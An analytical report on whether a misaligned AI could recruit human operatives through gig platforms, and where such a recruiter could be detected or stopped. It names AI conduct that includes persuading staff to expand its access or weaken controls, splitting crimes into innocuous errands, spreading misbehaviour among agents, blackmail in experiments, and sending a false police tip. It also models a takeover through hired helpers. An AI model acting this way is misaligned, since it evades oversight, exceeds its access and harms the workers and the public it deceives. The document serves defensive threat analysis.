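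Payments for small jobs need not be large, as the Leyton fire showed. Mehta and Deshkumar say RentAHuman has an escrow system, in which a third party holds the payment until the work is done. This gives workers less reason to worry that an unknown client won't pay. It also gives another organization a record of the job.

Checking the work is harder. A photograph can show that someone visited a gate, but operatives can now fake photographs and documents with AI, as one of Iran's recruits allegedly did. SCSP expects AI to evaluate agents' reports as they arrive, and software would be good at noticing contradictions. But consistent reports can still be false, as MI5's were. An AI in hiding would probably lack the satellite pictures and intercepted messages that a state could use to check them.

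The AI could check much more reliably whether a person had done what it asked if the task involved a computer system it could already see. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) suggests that an AI working inside an organization might persuade a systems manager to expand its access by saying it needed that access to do its job. The AI could confirm at once whether the manager had done so. It would not need to pay the manager or pretend to be human, and the manager might think the request was routine work.

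### Nobody to arrest, but many records

Investigators can't arrest an AI case officer or offer it leniency in return for names. Human recruiters who work remotely already have much of this protection. British police could not reach the people in Russia who had written to Earl, and Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers are ever caught. An AI's immunity from arrest is therefore less of an advantage over remote recruiters than over a case officer posted abroad.

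However, an AI runs on computers, and if its developer or a cloud company owns them, that company may keep records of what the AI does. Krook discusses chat logs as evidence against a user who plans a crime. Investigators could use the same kind of logs to identify everyone an AI had contacted. One set of server records could expose hundreds of people who had never met, whereas Earl's phone exposed a single group of men.

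Copies of the same model are also likely to use similar wording and cover stories. If one person recognized an approach, investigators could look for others like it, much as Citizen Lab did with the CIA's websites. Separating operatives from one another would do little to protect them if they had all received nearly the same messages.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a related reason for copies to behave alike. Training AI agents to work in teams rewards them for following other agents' instructions and copying their tactics, so one agent may be able to spread misbehavior by demonstrating it or asking for help. In the AISI incident, later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. An AI could therefore find helpers more easily among other AI agents than among people, but the agents might all repeat the same mistake.

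### Handing over an operative

A case officer's posting ends after a few years, and the operative then has to get used to a new handler. An AI could avoid this by keeping the same persona and passing the complete conversation history to another copy. But if the developer withdrew the model and no copy replaced it, the operative would stop hearing from the handler he thought of as a friend. Left unpaid and confused, he would have a reason to talk.

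SCSP warns that agents who discovered they had risked their lives for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. The students who knew their partner was an AI still came to feel closer to it, but nobody had deceived them into a dangerous relationship. Someone hired for a single errand would probably care much less, especially if he had registered on a site that advertises jobs working for AI agents.

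### A rough calculation

The chances of success depend on how many people drop out at each step:

**completed tasks = people approached × share who agree × share who perform**

Suppose an AI approaches 1,000 people about a paid errand, 2% agree, and half of those do it. That gives ten completed errands. These values are assumptions, and the share who agree is more uncertain than the share who then do the errand. If 25% to 75% of those who agreed did it, the total would be between five and 15. If 0.1% to 10% agreed and half of those did it, the total would be between 0.5 and 50.

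The share of people who agree is therefore the bigger unknown, and the available evidence barely narrows the range. Almost half of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers installed an app for the AI, but Ukraine's surrender campaign had fewer than one confirmed surrender per 100 applications, even though the applicants had come forward themselves.

Each approach also carries some risk of exposure. If every approach has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the operation, 1,000 approaches have a 63% chance of doing so. With 10,000 approaches, exposure is almost certain. If the first exposure ends everything, the expected result is roughly:

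**completed tasks before exposure = share who agree × share who perform ÷ chance of exposure per approach**

The expected total does not depend on how many people are approached, so an AI that held hundreds of conversations at once would only reach the same total sooner. That speed could still help if investigators were slow to react.

The table uses assumed values for three cases. The fifth column ignores exposure, and the last stops at the first exposure.

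| Assumed case | Agree | Perform | Exposure per approach | Tasks from 1,000 approaches | Tasks before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid errand | 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Secrets, asked for at once | 0.01% | 50% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Secrets, after months of contact | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 5 | 1 |

On these values, an AI that immediately asked strangers for secrets would be exposed about 200 times for each success, on average. Months of contact improve the result 200-fold. The dispute over in-person contact is about whether software can produce that improvement without a human officer.

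An operation can survive exposure. Russian recruiters can lose an operative, open a new account and carry on, so approaching more people gets more tasks completed. An AI could do the same only if its developers failed to trace the recruitment attempt to it or could not switch it off.

### Arguments for and against the threat model

An AI would also need a reason to look for operatives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published arguments about this, including Dung's argument that a misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity because this would help it achieve a wide range of goals. Espionage cases can't test that argument, because the principals in them were states. They are better evidence of what such an AI could get people to do if it tried.

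Krook thinks hiring people makes AI considerably more dangerous. He argues that an AI agent could commit physical crimes by dividing a plan into errands that are legal on their own, so that the workers would not know what they were part of. He says earlier researchers wrongly assumed AI would need advanced robots for such crimes. Mehta and Deshkumar write that criminals have traditionally had to find helpers through slow channels, such as personal contacts and hidden forums. They compare sites like RentAHuman, which sell physical work, to services that sell CAPTCHA solutions.

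The argument is strong for one-off tasks, since people have already accepted dangerous jobs from strangers online for little money. It is much weaker for a takeover that depends on many such tasks. If a plan needs ten errands and each has an 80% chance of success, all ten will succeed only about 11% of the time. An AI could retry the failed errands, but it would have to know which ones had failed, and each retry would add to the risk of exposure.

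Krook's scenarios sometimes go well beyond errands. In one, a user asks an AI agent to make lots of money and returns weeks later to find an illegal pyramid scheme, with a company and regular meetings organized by hired workers. A real request he quotes from RentAHuman was for someone to bring a man a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. A worker could deliver the Pepsi without trusting anyone, but a pyramid scheme needs people who keep working together and bringing in money.

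An AI seeking secrets or access to protected systems may find its best targets among people who already work with it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) examines how an AI might mislead staff at AI companies into weakening the controls on it. These people would already be asking the AI for help, so its approach would be more like a trusted colleague asking for a favor than a foreign officer meeting a stranger.

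Levy and colleagues asked eight experts about five scenarios, and the experts disagreed widely about which were most dangerous. They also disagreed about whether an emotional bond could win over an insider. Experts who gave low estimates cited monitoring and the difficulty of coordinating a long deception, while those who gave high estimates tended to assume that the AI had already overcome these barriers, so the two groups were partly estimating different things. Levy and colleagues expect current models to attempt manipulation very rarely unless someone prompts them to. They add that a failed attempt might reduce the danger by making a person more suspicious.

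An AI that already had an employee's access might not need to recruit anyone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that companies may give AI agents employee-like permissions to carry out AI research. A misaligned agent with those permissions could influence how the company trains more capable successors. This is a reason to doubt that an AI takeover would require human operatives, but it doesn't suggest that a takeover is less likely.

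AI may not always need humans to carry out physical tasks. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer treat physical ability as an important difference between human and AI insiders, at least for now, but note that robots are narrowing the gap. They also thought AI was unlikely to turn hostile merely because of plans to decommission it. Anthropic's blackmail experiments, published later in 2025, weaken that claim, though they were set at a fictional company.

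The evidence is thinnest for a lasting human organization under an AI's control. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post whose author is "very uncertain", argues that a misaligned AI unable to take over by direct physical means would build a movement of followers ranging from true believers to opportunists. Believers might work without pay and bring in their friends, which would solve the AI's problems of paying and finding operatives.

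A movement that recruits openly is much easier to notice than a spy network, and its members can compare what the AI has told them. Its human leaders would also have their own goals. They would meet the followers in person, control the bank accounts and decide which instructions to pass on, so they could stop obeying the AI and keep control of the organization.

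## Points at which an AI recruiter could be detected or stopped

Suppose an AI agent uses a hiring site to pay a man $25 to photograph the delivery entrance of an office building. The model's developer, the hiring site, the payment firm, the man himself and perhaps the police could each notice something wrong, but most of them see only a small part of the operation.

### From the AI system to the street

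The developer is usually best placed to detect an AI recruiter, because its records may show why the AI wanted the photograph and what else it has ordered. In September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had told its model Claude that they were a security firm doing defensive tests, and who had split their attack into harmless-looking steps. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026), Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against roughly 30 organizations. So a developer can detect a plan that has been split up this way, although a few of the break-ins succeeded. The developer can't see this activity if somebody runs the model on their own computers.

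The hiring site can see the offer and the account's other posts, but not what the photograph is for. The payment firm sees even less, since $25 sent to a stranger looks like any other payment for a small job. When RentAHuman launched, it paid workers through cryptocurrency wallets with no traditional safeguards, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Some jobs may involve no payment at all. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of the 37 offers marked as completed on the site had no hired worker on record. They suspect that posters often get applicants to do the work as part of applying and never pay them, though some posters may have closed their offers without getting any work done.

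The worker can notice things that the site's software doesn't check for. Reece Rogers, a Wired writer, accepted a $110 job on RentAHuman to deliver flowers to Anthropic. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that he dropped the job after learning it was a publicity stunt for an AI startup. The AI agent in charge sent him ten follow-up messages, sometimes only 30 minutes apart, and then began writing to his work email. But Rogers was looking for a story, and someone who needs the $110 has much less reason to ask about the purpose of the delivery.

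The police are usually the last to find out about an AI recruiter, unless a worker or a company alerts them early. They also have to sort real reports from machine-made ones. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (October 2026) reported that Claude had sent a false tip through a Philadelphia police website. A spam filter stopped it before detectives saw it. The same kind of filter could also discard a worker's true but strange report of being hired by a machine.

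### Screening job offers

Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the 303 RentAHuman offers they had collected. Some rules checked for wording about creating accounts, sharing passwords or keeping the work confidential, and others for contact outside the site or many openings at low pay. The rules flagged 52 offers, including all 51 that the researchers had labeled abusive. There was one false positive, not counting obvious test posts and spam.

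This almost perfect result may not hold for new offers, because the researchers wrote the rules after labeling the same 303 offers. They present this order as a safeguard that kept the rules from influencing the labels. It mostly did, although they settled two borderline cases as abusive after the rules had flagged them. But someone who already knows which offers a rule has to catch can adjust it until it catches them, and the rule may then fit the habits of a few posters. For example, seven of the 12 reconnaissance offers came from a single automated system. A rule that matched that system's wording would catch all seven but might miss the next poster's offers.

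The researchers could have tested their rules more fairly by writing them from the about 173 offers that appeared in the site's first five days, then trying them on the other 130. Even then, the posters would have had little reason to hide, since the site did not seem to be moderating offers at all. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated poster could get around the rules, which they call a minimum baseline.

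The rule that flags offers with many openings at low pay caught 34 of the 51 abusive offers. It works well against someone buying 500 social media followers, but a recruiter who wants one photograph needs only one person. It would also be hard to ban suspicious errands without banning ordinary business. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* lists "recon" among the types of work RentAHuman advertised, and the *Opportunity Policy* of Terac, another hiring platform, includes site inspections and mystery shopping. Photographing a delivery entrance would fit any of these categories.

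### Identity checks on the people who post tasks

Some established platforms ask both clients and workers to identify themselves. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* requires both to give accurate details and lets the company request more information to verify their identity. The platform's *Acceptable Use Policy* lets the company block a transaction or withhold funds, and workers can report a task through a link. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bans unlawful tasks, but its *Global Terms of Service* disclaim any control over whether tasks are legal.

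Newer sites built for AI agents seem more concerned with checking workers than clients. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, invites clients to check a worker's verification or let their AI agent choose someone. It mentions no identity check on clients. Gigclaw's *Legal & Policies* (2026) requires workers to provide government identity documents before they can be paid. KlawWorker, a similar small site, asks workers for accurate personal information, while an AI agent needs an access token, enough money and a legal job description. These checks may protect clients from dishonest workers, but they do little to help workers who doubt a client.

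Checking the client's identity would help even if no person had ordered the task. If a misaligned AI posted an errand through the account of someone who had asked it for something harmless, the police could contact that person, who might know nothing about the errand but could cut off the AI's access. The check would be much less useful if the AI had stolen the account.

### Telling workers that an AI is hiring them

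Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, companies must design AI systems meant to deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The disclosure must come no later than the first interaction, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty. Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) says an AI agent must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

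An AI agent that followed these rules could not recruit anyone under a false flag, because it would have to name its principal. But a misaligned AI that hides its plans from its developer is unlikely to reveal them to a stranger, and a criminal can tell a model to pose as a person, as Gressel and colleagues did in their experiment. The rules are more useful when nobody intends to deceive and the agent would otherwise not mention that it is an AI.

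Job advertisements may also fall outside the disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The draft guidelines from May 2026 covered third parties whom an AI agent contacts on its user's behalf, according to National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026). But they excluded indirect interaction, in which a person only receives what an AI has produced, as Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026) explains. On that reading, an advertisement on a website might not count as an interaction until a worker replies and the AI agent writes back.

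### Limits on spending

A spending limit enforced by a bank or hiring site doesn't depend on the AI being honest. KlawWorker requires an AI agent to have enough money in its account, which acts as a crude limit if the operator deposits only a little. Mehta and Deshkumar want a person to approve any offer above a set level of risk, judged by its price, the number of workers and the type of task. They also want the software that connects AI models to hiring sites to block high-risk tasks until a person approves them.

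A spending limit may not stop dangerous errands, because they can be cheap. At RentAHuman's median price of $25, an AI agent limited to $200 a month could still pay for eight. Requiring a person to approve every new worker would be safer. Krook warns that reviewing each of an agent's decisions would make the technology extremely slow, and that companies have strong economic reasons to cut back on human supervisors. Delay is less of a problem here, because most agents would hire strangers far less often than they open web pages or send emails.

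### When a crime has no guilty mind behind it

If all these checks fail and somebody gets hurt, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* examines this problem mainly under English law. The worker may not have known about the crime and so may lack the intent needed for a conviction. A court cannot try the AI, because the law does not treat it as a person. The user may have asked for something legal, and the developer may not have foreseen what the AI would do.

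English law has long dealt with deceived helpers through the innocent-agent principle, in which an "agent" is a person whom somebody else uses to commit a crime. Krook's example is a man named Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and, not knowing about the poison, handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife. The example is imperfect because Saunders had meant the apple for his wife, but it shows how a court can hold the guilty person responsible instead of the innocent helper. If a misaligned AI gave the instructions, there may be no guilty person to convict.

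Krook works through five scenarios and asks who would be liable in each.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent turns a lawful request into a crime | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user deliberately orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A group of users gives the instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
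| Several AI agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He also includes the AI agent as a fourth party, which makes 20 combinations. Liability is clear in one, depends on factors such as knowledge or negligence in ten, and is absent in nine. The AI itself accounts for five of those nine, so the totals make the gap look larger than it is. They also don't measure how often real crimes would go unpunished. The first row is more revealing because the worker is the only party in it who could be liable.

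### Krook's proposals and the objections to them

Krook would make more use of strict liability, which holds someone responsible without proof that they intended the harm or were careless. Users would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, much as British law treats the keepers of dangerous animals. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to society as a whole, like chemical manufacturers whose products get into waterways. He also suggests that courts infer a company's state of mind from its policies and practices, an idea from Australian law. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards.

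He rejects punishing the AI itself. If a court banned one copy, the user could start again in a new chat, and banning the whole model would punish every copy that had done nothing wrong.

Krook raises several objections to his own proposals. The keeper of a dangerous animal is liable because he knows it is dangerous, but an AI agent may commit a crime without having misbehaved before. Asking what the user knew brings back the problem of foresight that strict liability was supposed to avoid. Developers have studied attacks on their systems for more than 20 years and still can't prevent them all, so strict liability could punish a company for failing to stop attacks it is already trying to prevent, though Krook thinks it would also make companies more careful. His proposed crime of bypassing safeguards could apply to researchers who do it to find weaknesses.

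Krook would also hold workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and he expects courts to require more care from them over time, for instance when an AI agent asks them to accept a huge transfer of money. Extending strict liability to workers seems the weakest of his proposals, because a worker who becomes suspicious halfway through an errand would have to admit to an offense to report it. English law may already reach people who deliberately avoid finding out what they are involved in, without strict liability.

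### What carries over from counterintelligence

Counterintelligence services have good reason to make it safe for people to come forward, and the reason is at least as strong when the recruiter is an AI. Krook notes that a worker may be the only person the police can identify, so they have a strong incentive to hold him responsible. But he may also have messages from the AI that show whether its user asked for the crime, and prosecutors who threaten him could lose their best evidence. It would make more sense to promise leniency to workers who report promptly, as German law already allows for people who stop spying.

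Hiring sites could also pay workers who stop a job because they reasonably suspect something is wrong. On RentAHuman, these workers may lose their pay, since the client has to approve the job first. Some workers would invent suspicions to get paid, but a site could afford a few mistaken payments of $25.

Investigators could also take over an AI's conversations, as the Germans took over captured Soviet radios. With the developer's help, investigators could write to workers in the AI's name, call off the remaining errands and ask what had already happened. A worker who had only received text messages would be unlikely to notice the change.

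Recruiting a defector would not work against an AI recruiter. Defectors such as Vitaly Yurchenko and Florentino Aspillaga could expose agents because they had worked inside the opposing service. An AI recruiter has no colleague who might resent his boss or need money. Investigators could question another copy of the same model, but a copy that had not taken part in the operation would have no information about it, and one that had might lie. If the AI had hired a human intermediary to meet people on its behalf, investigators could try to recruit him by the usual methods.
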